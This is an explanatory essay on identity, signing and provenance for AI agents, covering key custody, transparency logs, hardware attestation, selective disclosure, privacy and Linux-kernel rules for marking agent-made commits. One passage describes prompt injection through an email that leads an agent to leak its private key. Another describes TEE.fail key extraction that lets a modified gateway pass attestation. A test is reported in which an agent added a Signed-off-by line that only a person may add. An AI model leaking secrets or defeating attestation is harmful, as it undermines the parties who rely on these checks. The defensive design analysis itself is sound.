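Only the upper two of KYA-OS's three conformance levels include revocation and a full check of the delegation at each request, so a service that needs to stop a compromised agent should ask for at least Level 2. According to the project's code repository, KYA-OS publishes revocations in a status list, and they cascade, so if the employee revokes the assistant's permission, any permission the assistant passed on to another agent also ends.

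KYA-OS supports two types of DID with different weaknesses. A `did:key` name comes directly from the public key, so the owner can't replace a stolen key without changing the name. With `did:web`, the owner publishes the current key on a website, which allows key changes but brings back the dependence on domain names and web certificates. Other types of DID rely on other systems, so a receiver's software may be unable to check a valid DID.

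Credentials also need a trusted issuer. A fraudster can create a DID, issue himself a credential as the finance manager, and sign everything correctly, so the bank needs a list of the issuers that may certify a finance manager.

### Registries and curated lists

A registry operator can check agents itself and publish their keys. ANS started out this way. The IETF draft *ANS* (2025) describes a registry where agents register and then receive and renew certificates. Or a company can keep its own list of accepted signers, much as C2PA keeps a trust list for media certificates.

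Under A2A, whoever runs the agents must decide which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do after a revocation (Lin, 2026, *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*). Even with the right key, a signature check fails if another program has changed the signed content. Lin, who writes for the gateway maker API7.ai, reports that the company's own gateway invalidates the signatures on agent cards by rewriting addresses in them.

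| Method | Whom the receiver trusts | How a key stops being valid | What one compromise exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange | Each partner | The partner tells everyone | That partner's messages |
| Web certificates | Every accepted authority and the DNS | It expires, or the authority revokes it | Almost any domain if a thief controls an authority, one domain if he controls its account |
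| SPIFFE federation | Each partner's authority | It expires, often within hours | All programs in one trust domain |
| DIDs with credentials | The credentials' issuers, and the DNS for `did:web` | The owner replaces the key, or the issuer revokes the credential | Everyone the issuer may certify, or one agent if a thief has only its key |
| Registry | The registry's operator | The operator removes it | Every agent in the registry |
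| Company's own list | Its own staff | Staff delete it | That company's decisions |

### What a key should identify

If vendor B signs everything with one company key, responsibility is clear, but a thief with that key could impersonate every product vendor B sells. The assistant also couldn't tell a test version from the real service. Most companies approve specific services, so a key for each deployment, such as the research agent in production, fits their rules better. A key for each running instance lets vendor B shut out a single hacked copy, but instances change too often for customers to list their keys.

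Vendor B can combine the three by having its company key certify the deployment's key, which then certifies each instance's key for an hour. The assistant only has to store the company key and the name of the deployment it accepts.

The model version works better as a statement in the signed record, since thousands of companies may use the same model. AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1*, a draft format for records of agent runs, does this. Its sample record names a production deployment with a SPIFFE identifier and lists the model, the policy and the signing key in separate fields. It also gives a hash of a Claude model's weights. Anthropic doesn't release those weights, so vendor B couldn't compute the hash and would have to rely on Anthropic for it.

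### Keeping the key away from the agent

An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent reveal any secret it can read. If vendor B stores the private key in a file that the research agent can open, the attacker could hide a line in an email telling the agent to include the key in its summary. He could then sign messages on his own computer, where vendor B couldn't log them, until the key expired or someone revoked it. If a separate program holds the key, he can request signatures only while he controls the agent, and the program can log or refuse each request. Ghosh's signer and Maxwell's proxy both keep secrets where the agent can't read them.

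Vouched's documentation requires agents to generate their own keys, so that registries never receive a private key and a careless one cannot leak it. But "agent" here should mean the software around the model, not the model itself. SecureW2 similarly says that the private key never leaves the agent's computing environment, which offers little protection if the model can run commands there.

### Old signatures from short-lived keys

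Suppose the research agent signs its summary at 10:20 on 3 March with a key whose certificate expires at 11:00. In September, the company disputes the payment. A simple check would reject the genuine signature because the certificate has expired. But if the company ignores the expiry date, it might accept a message forged by someone who stole the key in August and backdated the message to 3 March.

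The company needs outside evidence that the signature existed before 11:00, such as a timestamp from an independent service or an entry in a transparency log. Sigstore uses a log for this purpose. Someone must also keep the certificate and the public key of the authority that issued it, because vendor B may have replaced that authority's key by September. Vendor B could prevent later theft of its private keys by deleting each one when it expires, but its customers would have to trust that it had done so.

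Revoking a key early also requires reliable timestamps. If vendor B discovers that a thief had the key from 10:40, the company can still accept signatures that the log recorded before then. IETF's *AIP* (2026), an Internet-Draft on agent identity, provides for immediate revocation of a compromised agent. It leaves prompt injection out of scope, so someone still has to detect the attack before the agent can be revoked.

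### SCITT receipts and witnesses

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe a general design for logging signed statements. The design is known as SCITT, and the IETF published it as RFC 9943. It generalises Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for web certificates. The examples concern software, but the log doesn't need to understand the statements it records. A supplier could use it for bank details:

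1. The supplier signs a statement that names itself as the issuer and its bank details as the subject. It can sign a hash if it doesn't want to show the details to the log's operator.
2. The operator checks the signature against its trust anchors and applies its registration policy, which might admit only registered companies.
3. The operator adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains the statement.
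4. The supplier attaches the receipt to the statement. The assistant can check it offline with the operator's public key.

The operator must also log its own policy and trust anchors, so auditors can check whether it followed the rules in force at the time. Microsoft already runs a ledger that issues SCITT-style receipts for signed code.

If the supplier changes banks, it can register a new statement on the same subject, but the old receipt will still verify, so the assistant should look up the latest statement before it pays. Birkholz and colleagues also tell receivers to reject statements that lack a receipt from a log they trust, since an issuer might otherwise register only some of its statements.

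Receivers have to decide for themselves which issuers and log operators to trust. RFC 9943 doesn't specify how to revoke compromised keys, but it describes how a log operator can recover if someone steals the operator's key. The operator can return the log to its state before the theft and issue new receipts under a new key.

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, one with account 4471 and one with account 9920, and issue valid receipts from both. RFC 9943 relies on auditors to discover this and has no separate role for witnesses. Adding witnesses could stop the fraud earlier, because an honest witness won't countersign two conflicting versions.

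Suppose there are *n* witnesses, receivers require *k* countersignatures, and *f* dishonest witnesses will sign both versions. Together, the two versions need 2*k* countersignatures. The dishonest witnesses can supply 2*f* and the honest ones at most *n* − *f*, so the fraud requires

2*f* + (*n* − *f*) ≥ 2*k*, or *f* ≥ 2*k* − *n*.

If there are five witnesses and receivers require four countersignatures, the operator needs at least three dishonest witnesses. If receivers require only three countersignatures, one dishonest witness may be enough. But under the stricter rule, receivers would have to reject new entries whenever two witnesses were offline.

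### Hardware as a trust anchor

A log shows which key signed a statement, but not which program used the key. Some processors can provide evidence of which program it was if it runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which encrypts the program's memory to protect it from the machine's operator. The processor hashes the program's code and signs the hash with a key that receivers can trace to the chip maker. Receivers therefore rely on a company such as Intel or AMD to identify the program.

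cMCP, an open-source gateway for MCP calls, can run in a TEE. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, it works as follows:

1. Before it accepts any calls, the gateway measures its own code, policy and configuration and includes the result in a hardware attestation. It repeats this whenever it reloads the policy.
2. It checks each call against the policy and allows it, blocks it or removes part of it.
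3. It adds the call and the decision to a chain of hashes.
4. At the end of the session, it signs a TRACE record with a key that never leaves the TEE. It can also produce a record for each call.

Sealing the key improves on ordinary logs, which anyone with the signing key could rewrite and sign again. But the receiver also has to check how the gateway was running. In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs forbidden calls but lets them through. On an ordinary computer, it can produce signed records without hardware protection.

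Siddique (2026) describes the limits of cMCP as of July in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*. The cMCP record covers which tools the agent called, how the gateway decided and which policy it had loaded, but attestation of the tool server was still "Phase 2 work". In the supplier payment, vendor B could prove that its gateway allowed the mail search under an approved policy, but not that vendor C's server returned the real email. Archestra's software catalogue includes a small project for the server side that lets clients check an MCP server's code through an Intel attestation.

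In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would provide neutral governance for TRACE. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, developed the specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the foundation. TRACE combines existing standards, including SPIFFE for names, SLSA for build records and SCITT for logging. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, claims in Infosecurity Magazine that widespread use of TRACE would let companies set limits on their agents and prove how the agents behaved. cMCP cannot fully deliver this today, because an agent may act without going through the gateway.

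### TEE.fail

Hardware attestation also depends on the processor keeping its own key secret. SC Media reports that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted secret keys, including keys for signing attestations, from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors. Their attack, TEE.fail, needs physical access to the machine but only cheap equipment. An attacker with an attestation key could make a modified gateway look like an approved one. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

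Siddique acknowledges that cMCP's guarantees assume an attacker without physical possession of the machine. This is a serious limitation when vendor B runs its own servers, because a dishonest vendor B could extract the key, and the company wants protection from exactly that vendor. The evidence is stronger if vendor B rents machines from a cloud provider that has no interest in the payment. The company would then need to trust the provider and confirm that the machine is in the provider's data centre.

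By default, cMCP treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours, and MITRE has published a draft framework for continuous checks. More frequent checks could catch a program that changes after it starts, but they wouldn't stop someone with a stolen attestation key, who could forge each new check.

### Gatekeepers or strangers

A few central authorities would make checking simple. A small vendor could prove its identity once and then deal with hundreds of companies, and a receiver would have one place to learn about stolen keys. Siddique proposes an open format for evidence with a commercial authority to vouch for it, similar to web certificates. He admits that this could concentrate power again, and that the largest company using the format could steer it towards its own needs. An authority could also charge high fees or reject a competitor, whose agents might then be unable to find customers.

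Supporters of open systems want to avoid this. In the Linux Foundation's announcement of ANS, Wei Chen of the DNS company Infoblox praises a system with "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper". Infoblox and the domain registrar GoDaddy back ANS and have a commercial interest in DNS-based identity. The argument still has some merit because almost anyone can afford a domain, but that includes fraudsters. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, would nevertheless make an agent eligible for financial transactions once its owner proves control of a domain.

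*Trust Index Open Specification* (2026) describes a payment agent that can verify an invoicing agent's domain and find its identity in a transparency log, but neither check shows whether to trust the invoicing agent with $50,000. The specification proposes an index that collects evidence from these logs to help receivers judge unfamiliar agents. If most companies relied on the same index, its operator would become a gatekeeper too.

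The company in the supplier payment example can list vendors A, B and C itself, without waiting for a global solution, and let SPIFFE or web certificates handle key changes. If its assistant also finds new agents online, the company can limit what it accepts from them, for example by allowing a product description but not a new account number.

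## What does detailed provenance reveal, and to whom?

To judge the research agent's summary, the assistant would like to see the emails, tools and model behind it. But if every program attached all it knew and passed it on, each party to the supplier payment would learn things it doesn't need to know:

| Who reads the record | What the reader would learn |
|---|---|
| Vendor C | The employee's name and exact words, and that the mail search is for a payment |
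| Vendor B | The same, plus the company's approval rules if vendor A includes its instructions |
| Vendor A | Who wrote the three emails, and which model and internal tools vendor B uses |
| The bank | All of this, including which AI vendors the company uses |
| The supplier, in a dispute | What other people wrote about its account |
| Anyone who can read a shared log | When and how often the company pays, even if every entry is only a hash |

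### People and firms

The list of sources could cause the worst harm to a person. Suppose a clerk at the supplier wrote one of the three emails to warn that her manager had switched the account for his own benefit. If the supplier later sees the record, it can identify her and retaliate. The employee's risk grows over time, because years of her signed and timestamped requests would show when she works and what she gets wrong. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists harms that its media standard might cause, including authorities inferring criminal intent from historical provenance records.

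Checking a record can also expose the person who checks it. C2PA warns that a server hosting part of a manifest could track everyone who fetches it. If vendor C's signed emails came as links, vendor C would learn whenever the bank or an investigator opened one. A record that the receiver can verify offline avoids this.

Firms mostly risk losing trade secrets and helping attackers. C2PA calls the prompts and reference files listed in a manifest a "recipe", and a competitor could use vendor B's list as one. An attacker can also use tool names and version numbers to work out which known flaws to try. A firm can protect itself by contract, but the clerk has no contract with any of the vendors and may not know that an agent read her email.

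The case for detailed records is still strong. Wee (2026) points out in *Trust by design* that the more autonomously a tool acts, the harder it is to reconstruct why it took an action.

### The World Privacy Forum on C2PA

*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a September 2025 review by the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, examines privacy problems in media credentials. It cites an election expert who tested C2PA on an observation mission and feared "the threat of persecution through metadata". Such metadata can identify a particular phone and its owner. C2PA has moved the identification of people into a separate group's specification, which accepts government identity documents and social media accounts as proof of identity.

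C2PA responds that nobody has to include sensitive information. Its *Due Diligence Actions* lists anonymous and pseudonymous signing among its protections, and C2PA asks toolmakers in its specification to let creators choose what to include. The World Privacy Forum replies that C2PA can't force toolmakers to follow this guidance. It adds that creators could feel pressured to include metadata because C2PA-based systems may treat its absence as a sign of untrustworthiness. C2PA's harms document says that people may have legitimate reasons to leave credentials out. Agents would face the same conflict if vendor A refused every summary without a manifest.

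C2PA also lets someone who reuses a file redact, or remove, an assertion from an earlier manifest. An example in Adobe's software library *c2pa 0.83.0* (2026) removes a photo's GPS position, with personal data given as the reason, and the result still validates as "trusted".

In the supplier payment, vendor A could remove vendor B's list of emails before sending the payment order to the bank. But redaction has limits:

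- The new manifest must record which assertion is missing, and the assertion's label shows what kind of information it held.
- C2PA forbids the redaction of actions, so the bank would still see that vendor B's agent created the summary and when.
- Older copies may survive. C2PA acknowledges that someone could use a watermark or fingerprint to look up an earlier manifest that still contains the sensitive data.
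- Vendor B's signed claim still contains a hash of the removed assertion.

The remaining hash looks harmless, but it may be enough to recover what vendor A removed.

### Why a plain hash can leak

Suppose a record hides account number 4471 by giving only its SHA-256 hash. Nobody can reverse the hash function, but anyone can hash all 10,000 four-digit numbers and look for a match. An eight-digit number has 100 million possibilities, which a computer can try in ten seconds at ten million hashes a second. Receipts that hash a tool's inputs, such as search terms, have the same weakness if the inputs are easy to guess.

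A salted commitment prevents this. Vendor B picks a random value *s*, called a salt, and publishes

*c* = *H*(*s* ∥ 4471)

With a 128-bit salt, an attacker would have to try about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> salts for each possible account number. To open the commitment, vendor B reveals *s* and 4471, and the receiver recomputes *c*. Vendor B can't later claim that the number was 9920, because it would need to find another input with the same hash.

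Each value needs its own salt. If vendor B used one salt for the account number and the amount, opening the first would let the receiver guess the second. A keyed hash has a similar problem because it uses one secret for many values, so revealing the key to open one value exposes them all. Vendor B can instead use a secret key to generate a different salt for each value, so it doesn't have to store the salts.

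C2PA permits salts of 16 or 32 random bytes, stored in the assertion's header. One permitted form of redaction blanks the assertion's contents but keeps its container, so software that uses this form should also delete the salt. Otherwise, someone could again guess the contents and check the guesses against the remaining hash.

### Selective disclosure and agent cards

SD-JWT applies salted commitments to the fields of a signed JSON record. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, define the format, which the IETF published as RFC 9901 in November 2025. Buldini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who proves she is old enough to drink without showing her address. Vendor B could use it for a statement about its run:

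1. For each field it may want to hide, vendor B writes a short list with a new salt, the field's name and its value, such as `["x7Qp...", "model", "research-2"]`.
2. It encodes and hashes each list, puts the hashes in the record and signs the record.
3. It sends the assistant the signed record and only the lists it wants to reveal.
4. The assistant hashes each list it receives, finds the hash in the record and checks the signature.

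The assistant can then forward the same record to the bank with fewer lists, and vendor B's signature still verifies. Each hidden field leaves a 43-character hash, so hiding 20 source documents adds less than a kilobyte.

In *SD Agent*, an Internet-Draft from February with an expiry date of 1 September, Nandakumar and Jennings (2026) apply selective disclosure to A2A agent cards. They object that an ordinary card shows all of an agent's abilities to everyone, including attackers. In their design, a registry signs the card, and the agent then reveals different fields to the public, to colleagues and to engineers. Its name, description, version and public key are always visible, but its skills, provider and login methods can stay hidden.

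The draft needs more work:

- Its worked examples use the same salt for every field, so opening one field would make the others easier to guess.
- It says that the public should see only the names of an agent's skills, but its example hashes the whole skills list as one item. The agent would have to reveal every description or no skills at all.
- The registry hashes the encoded list, but the verification steps hash the decoded one. Software that followed both instructions literally would reject every disclosed field.

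It also claims that two receivers can't link the cards they see, but both would see the same public key. The agent's identifier has to stay the same when the registry reissues the card, so even a new key would not fully solve this.

### A different name for each reader

A company can make records harder to link by giving each receiver a different identifier for the same person. Vendor A could compute each identifier as a keyed hash of the employee's staff number and the receiver's name. Vendor C would then know her as `u-83a1`, and the bank would know her as `u-f20c`. They couldn't match these identifiers by themselves, but vendor A could recompute both in an investigation.

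Other fields can undo this. A trace identifier that every program copies forward links the records immediately. Nandakumar and Jennings recommend sending one interaction identifier from the A2A exchange into MCP requests so that auditors can match the logs.

A reused signature also links records, because its bytes stay the same. An IETF (2025) draft on a related format says that a holder who wants privacy needs a new single-use credential for each presentation. The issuer can produce these credentials in batches. Another IETF draft, which adapts SD-JWT to a binary format, warns that its credentials remain traceable even with these precautions, partly because the issuer can recognise every credential it signed.

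### Proving a fact without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove to a receiver that a statement about data is true without revealing the data. If vendor C signs a commitment to the account number, vendor B could prove that the committed number is on the company's approved list without showing which one it is. This would suit an auditor who needs to know that a payment followed the rules, but the bank still needs the number to send the money.

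*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a similar method for photographs. The method replaces a redacted C2PA assertion with a proof of a chosen fact about that assertion, and it works under the current specification. In three use cases, checking a proof took less than a second, and the proofs were small enough for normal provenance workflows.

That overhead may be acceptable for a payment, but it would add up over a task with hundreds of messages. For comparison, Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages take about a millisecond to verify. Creating a zero-knowledge proof also usually takes much more computing than checking it. The image results don't show how much computing it would take to prove that a large language model wrote a particular summary, which is a far larger calculation.

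The paper also warns about assertions with few possible values. Each proof reveals one fact, and the facts accumulate. Fourteen well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a four-digit account number, since 2<sup>14</sup> is 16,384 and there are only 10,000 possible numbers. Vendor B would have to limit the number of questions as well as the content of each answer.

### Records that open only in a dispute

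Vendor B could also encrypt the full record with an auditor's public key and send the encrypted copy with the summary. The assistant would store it unread. If the company disputed the payment, the auditor would decrypt it and compare the emails with the summary. C2PA describes how to encrypt an assertion and give it a neutral label, so that readers can't tell what kind of information it contains.

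The assistant can't check the encrypted contents beforehand, so a dishonest vendor B could send a false record or random bytes. Occasional audits would discourage this. The auditor also becomes an attractive target for attackers, because one stolen key would open every customer's records. Splitting the key among three organisations, so that any two must cooperate to decrypt a record, reduces that risk.

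Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A payment order, a summary and three emails would need five manifests, or about 21 kilobytes if each is 4,213 bytes, as in the earlier example. For 100,000 payments a year, that comes to about 2.1 gigabytes, not counting the emails themselves. The time needed to create manifests may matter more. C2PA says that creating a manifest is "not a lightweight operation", because the software has to sign it and may have to fetch credentials online, and recommends creating manifests as rarely as possible.

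### What the sender can leave out

Selective disclosure lets the sender choose what to show. If vendor B revealed only the second of the three emails, the signature would be valid and the email genuine, but the assistant would not see the third email's warning about outdated bank details.

A signed count of the emails the model read would let the assistant detect missing ones. If the count is three and vendor B reveals one email, the assistant can ask for the other two or refuse to pay. The count also reveals more about vendor B's work. The SD-JWT standard, by contrast, lets issuers add decoy digests, which are fake hashes that conceal how many fields are hidden. A vendor can't both hide the number of sources and let the receiver check that it has seen them all.

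Even the count is an unverified claim by vendor B, and so is the statement that C2PA recommends on whether a list of actions is complete. Sorting a log's entries lets the operator prove slightly more. If the entries for supplier S-118 on 3 March and 9 March are adjacent, the operator can prove that the log contains no entries for that supplier from the days between. The operator still can't prove that the mailbox contained no email from those days, because someone may have failed to log it.

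The receiver can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what the sender must reveal. The assistant could require every email from the past year that mentions the supplier's bank details, and treat a refusal as a reason to call the supplier. Vendor B could still hide its tools and model, which matter less for this decision. Any confidentiality labels should stay attached to the disclosed text.

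### Deleting from a log that never forgets

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can require an organisation to erase their personal data in some circumstances. Removing an entry from an append-only log breaks the hashes that depend on it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed the same conflict in its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains. It advised organisations to avoid putting personal data on a chain if this conflicts with data-protection principles, and said that technical impossibility does not excuse a failure to comply.

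Salted commitments partly solve this problem. A company can keep the clerk's email and its salt in an ordinary database and put only the commitment in the log. If she has a right to erasure, the company deletes the email and the salt, leaving 32 bytes that nobody can practically connect to her. The French regulator, CNIL, wrote in 2018 that deleting the secret behind a commitment comes close to erasure, though strictly speaking some data remains. With a plain hash, anyone who had a copy of the email or could guess its contents could still confirm that it had been logged. SCITT's option to log a hash instead of a full statement therefore needs a salt when the statement concerns a person.

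Deletion also has to reach the copies that vendors A and B or the bank received. Article 19 requires the company to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, so the company needs a list of who received what.

Once the email and salt are gone, nobody can use the commitment to settle a dispute. Article 17 allows organisations to keep data they need for legal claims or to meet a legal obligation. The company can therefore keep the evidence for as long as someone could challenge the payment, and then delete it. But it has to set a deletion date for each kind of record and make sure its vendors follow it.

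## How are commits, emails and documents made by agents marked?

A short label marking something as made by an agent reveals far less than a full log and takes almost no effort to add. Software projects have the most experience with such labels because most keep their history in Git, a program that stores each change as a commit with an author and a message.

### What Git records

Suppose Dana, a developer at vendor C, has a coding agent from vendor D fix a bug in the mail tool. The commit might contain:

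```
Author:     Dana Reyes <dana@vendor-c.example>
Committer:  Dana Reyes <dana@vendor-c.example>

Fix date filter in mailbox search

Co-authored-by: Coding Agent <agent@vendor-d.example>
Signed-off-by: Dana Reyes <dana@vendor-c.example>
```

A Git commit records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the project's history. The two differ when, for example, a maintainer applies somebody else's patch. Git copies both names from settings on the user's computer without checking them, so an agent that uses those settings appears as that user.

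The last two lines are trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of the message. Anyone can type any trailer, including "Signed-off-by", which is plain text despite its name. In Linux, a person adds it to certify that she has the right to contribute the code.

A commit can also carry a digital signature that covers the files, the earlier history, the names and the message. Deleting the co-author line then invalidates the signature. But if the agent can use Dana's key, her signature will appear on commits she has never read.

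Coding tools follow different conventions for marking commits. Anthropic's Claude Code adds a co-author line for Claude by default, which users can switch off. GitHub's Copilot coding agent lists itself as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Neither convention shows how much the agent wrote or whether anyone reviewed it.

Agents also don't reliably follow a project's rules. Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents* describes a test on the Linux source code in which one agent added a "Signed-off-by" line, which only a person may add, and another left no mark. Both followed the rules once the source code included a file of instructions for agents.

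### The Linux kernel's rule

Contributors to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, email patches to maintainers, who decide what to accept. In June 2025, according to the Linux news site LWN, the developer Sasha Levin revealed that a language model had generated one of his patches, which surprised the maintainer who had accepted it. A month later, Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed a disclosure requirement. Konstantin Ryabitsev objected that the kernel had long accepted automatically generated tests and documentation without requiring disclosure.

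The kernel adopted a rule in early 2026, but its wording did not last long:

| When | What contributors had to add |
|---|---|
| Kernel 7.1 | `Assisted-by:` with the agent's name and the model version |
| After a change proposed in July 2026 | `Assisted-by: LLM` |
| Early November 2026 | Nothing |

The wording for kernel 7.1 comes from Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated the July patch for comment. Its rationale was that model names gave proprietary companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. On 8 October, about 30 senior developers at the annual Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the tag, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the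 removal as a proposal on 16 October, but the Linux kernel documentation no longer mentions the tag. It still forbids agents to add "Signed-off-by" and requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to disclose when a tool created "a meaningful amount" of a contribution. They should name the tool, say which parts it affected, explain how they tested the result, and include the prompts or a summary of them. Spelling fixes, simple autocompletion and reformatting don't need to be disclosed.

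The Summit suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. But the letter is not part of the commit, so a developer investigating a bug years later would have to find it in the mailing-list archive.

Debian, a Linux distribution, considered a draft rule with an "[AI-Generated]" label, LWN reported, but had adopted no resolution by March 2026. NetBSD, another operating system, has banned AI-written code since 2024, according to iXBT's *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026).

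### How much goes unmarked?

In a message about the July patch, a kernel developer counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test version of kernel 7.2, about 5% of the total. Linux Stans cites LWN's later count for kernel 7.3, where 1,884 of 18,533 commits (10.2%) had the tag.

Actual use is almost certainly much higher. At the Summit, the graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90% of contributors use language models. His guess refers to people rather than patches, and would include someone who uses a model once a month. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski estimated that a third to a half of one batch of patches seemed to be AI-driven.

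If Kicinski's estimate applied to the whole kernel, and every tagged patch really was AI-driven, about 70% to 80% of AI-driven patches would have no tag. An untagged patch would still have a 26% to 44% chance of being AI-driven:

(33.3 − 10.2) / (100 − 10.2) ≈ 26%

(50 − 10.2) / (100 − 10.2) ≈ 44%

One batch may not be typical, but the calculation shows why a reviewer could learn something from the tag's presence but very little from its absence.

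Counts across many projects also miss agents' work when users have removed the traces that identify it. In 2025, Li, Zhang and Hassan collected about 456,000 pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) from five coding agents for their AIDev dataset. They searched for traces such as the agents' own accounts, typical branch names and Claude's co-author line.

### Should contributors have to disclose?

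The main reason to keep the tag was its usefulness to reviewers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, didn't care which model name people used. In an exchange that Koolstra quoted on the list in July 2026, he wrote that he only wanted a "signal" of LLM use. At the Summit, Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a `Not-assisted-by` tag, and Arnd Bergmann said it would be useful for deciding whom to spend time helping.

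Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks the project should care whether contributors understand their code, whatever tools they used. When Laurent Pinchart asked for some replacement for the tag, Torvalds sarcastically told him to stop using compilers. The comparison is not entirely fair, because reviewers read the source code that goes into a compiler, but they have to find mistakes in the code that comes out of a model. Still, Torvalds is right that a tag can't show whether the contributor understood the patch.

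The tag also gave honest contributors a reason not to disclose their use of AI. The guidelines allow maintainers to reject tool-generated work or review it later than other work, and Linux Stans reports that some people hid their use of AI because they feared a backlash. Torvalds worried that a compulsory tag would scare people away from the tools. Under the old rule, which Jeff Layton's July patch proposed deleting, leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work". This was hard to enforce because, as another developer pointed out, a submitter can deny using a model and nobody can prove otherwise. Corbet also knew of at least one maintainer who removed the tags before applying patches.

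It is also unclear how much help makes a patch "assisted". According to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), the kernel project now uses language models to review patches and write and edit commit messages. If a model finds a bug during review and the developer fixes it by hand, people can reasonably disagree about whether the patch needs a tag.

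Describing what the model did would avoid part of this problem. In a July message, Stoakes quoted Pinchart's suggestion of a note such as `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases`. Ryabitsev had already set up his agent to write `[design, codegen, tests]`. These notes would help a reviewer more than a model's name would, since model-written tests need different checks from model-written code. Another message in the debate proposed letting each part of the kernel set its own rules, so that only maintainers who would use the information have to collect it.

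LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a personal blog post, objects that without marks it is hard to tell later whether a model introduced a serious defect. It also argues that Linux could lose its legal protection in the United States, where the Copyright Office lets applicants claim only the parts that people wrote. If nobody knows which parts those are, the post says, nobody can enforce the licence that requires companies to share their modified versions. This goes too far, because the kernel contains decades of code from before coding agents existed. For a newer file, though, a record of who wrote what could matter a great deal in court.

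### Line-by-line records

A trailer applies to a whole commit, while *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the coding tool maker Cursor, records the origin of individual lines. A record might attribute lines 42 to 67 of a file to a particular Claude model and link to the conversation that produced them. The contributor can be labeled human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers both a person's edits to AI code and an AI's edits to a person's code, and doesn't indicate how much each contributed.

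To find out who wrote a line, a program takes these steps:

1. It uses Git's `blame` command to find the commit that last changed the line.
2. It looks up the trace record for that commit and file.
3. It finds the range of lines in the record that contains the line.

The specification is still at version 0.1.0 and open for comments. Its schema accepts only two-part version numbers, such as 1.0, so a strict validator would reject the specification's own examples. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from teams and rated the specification as something to assess (*Agent Trace*, 2026).

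Cursor doesn't specify where to store the records. One implementation, *agent-trace CLI*, shares them as Git notes, which are comments attached to a commit without changing it. Git doesn't download notes by default, so someone who copies the project normally gets the code without its trace records.

A record can include a hash of each range, so that a program can recognise code after it moves. The example uses 32-bit MurmurHash, which is fast, but an attacker can easily find two texts with the same hash. Even without an attacker, there is a 50% chance that two of about 77,000 different ranges will have the same hash.

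### How marks disappear

Developers often tidy their commit history before merging. Rebasing moves commits onto a newer version of the project, and squashing combines several commits into one. Both create new commits with new identifiers.

| What the developer does | Co-author line | Signature | Agent Trace record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebases | Stays | Lost unless someone signs again | Points to the old commit |
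| Squashes | Stays only if the new message includes it | Lost unless someone signs again | Points to the old commits |
| Copies the code into another project | Lost unless the copier adds it | Stays behind with the old commit | The hash may match if the text is unchanged |

Cursor expects implementers to try different solutions for rebases and merges. Jujutsu, an alternative to Git, gives each change an identifier that stays the same during a rebase, and Agent Trace can use this identifier instead.

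Squashing commits can also make a mark cover too much. If the agent wrote 20 lines in one commit and Dana wrote 480 in nine others, the combined commit may list the agent as co-author of all 500 lines.

### Signing with the agent's own key

All the labels so far are voluntary claims. *agentdiff*, a tool that records the agent, model and exact lines behind each commit, also signs its records. But if Dana controls the key, she can sign a false record.

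Vendor D could instead keep a signing key on its own servers, as a build service does under SLSA. A commit signed with that key would show that vendor D's platform produced it. The signature wouldn't violate the kernel's ban on agents adding "Signed-off-by", because it would identify the agent while Dana remained legally responsible.

An agent's signature can show that an agent took part, but no signature can show that a person wrote the code unaided. Dana could paste the agent's code into a new commit and sign it with her own key.

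### Emails and documents

Email standards have long separated a message's author from its sender. If the assistant emailed the supplier for the employee, "From" could name her and "Sender" could name the assistant. Another header, `Auto-Submitted`, has marked automatic messages since 2004, mainly to prevent endless loops of automatic replies. The value `auto-generated` would suit an email that the assistant sent without review, but a nightly backup report would carry the same value. No value indicates that a model drafted the message and a person approved it.

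The writing assistants in Gmail and Outlook put their drafts into the compose window, where the user can rewrite them or send them unchanged. Standard email headers can't show which the user did, and other companies' software wouldn't understand a custom header. A visible notice such as "My AI assistant sent this" is clearer to the reader, but someone quoting the email may delete it. A DKIM signature can reveal whether the notice was changed in transit, but not whether it is accurate.

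The kernel project deals with unreviewed emails by restricting what agents may do. An AI assistant that finds a bug may prepare the report and the fix, but must leave both for a person to review and "must never send anything itself".

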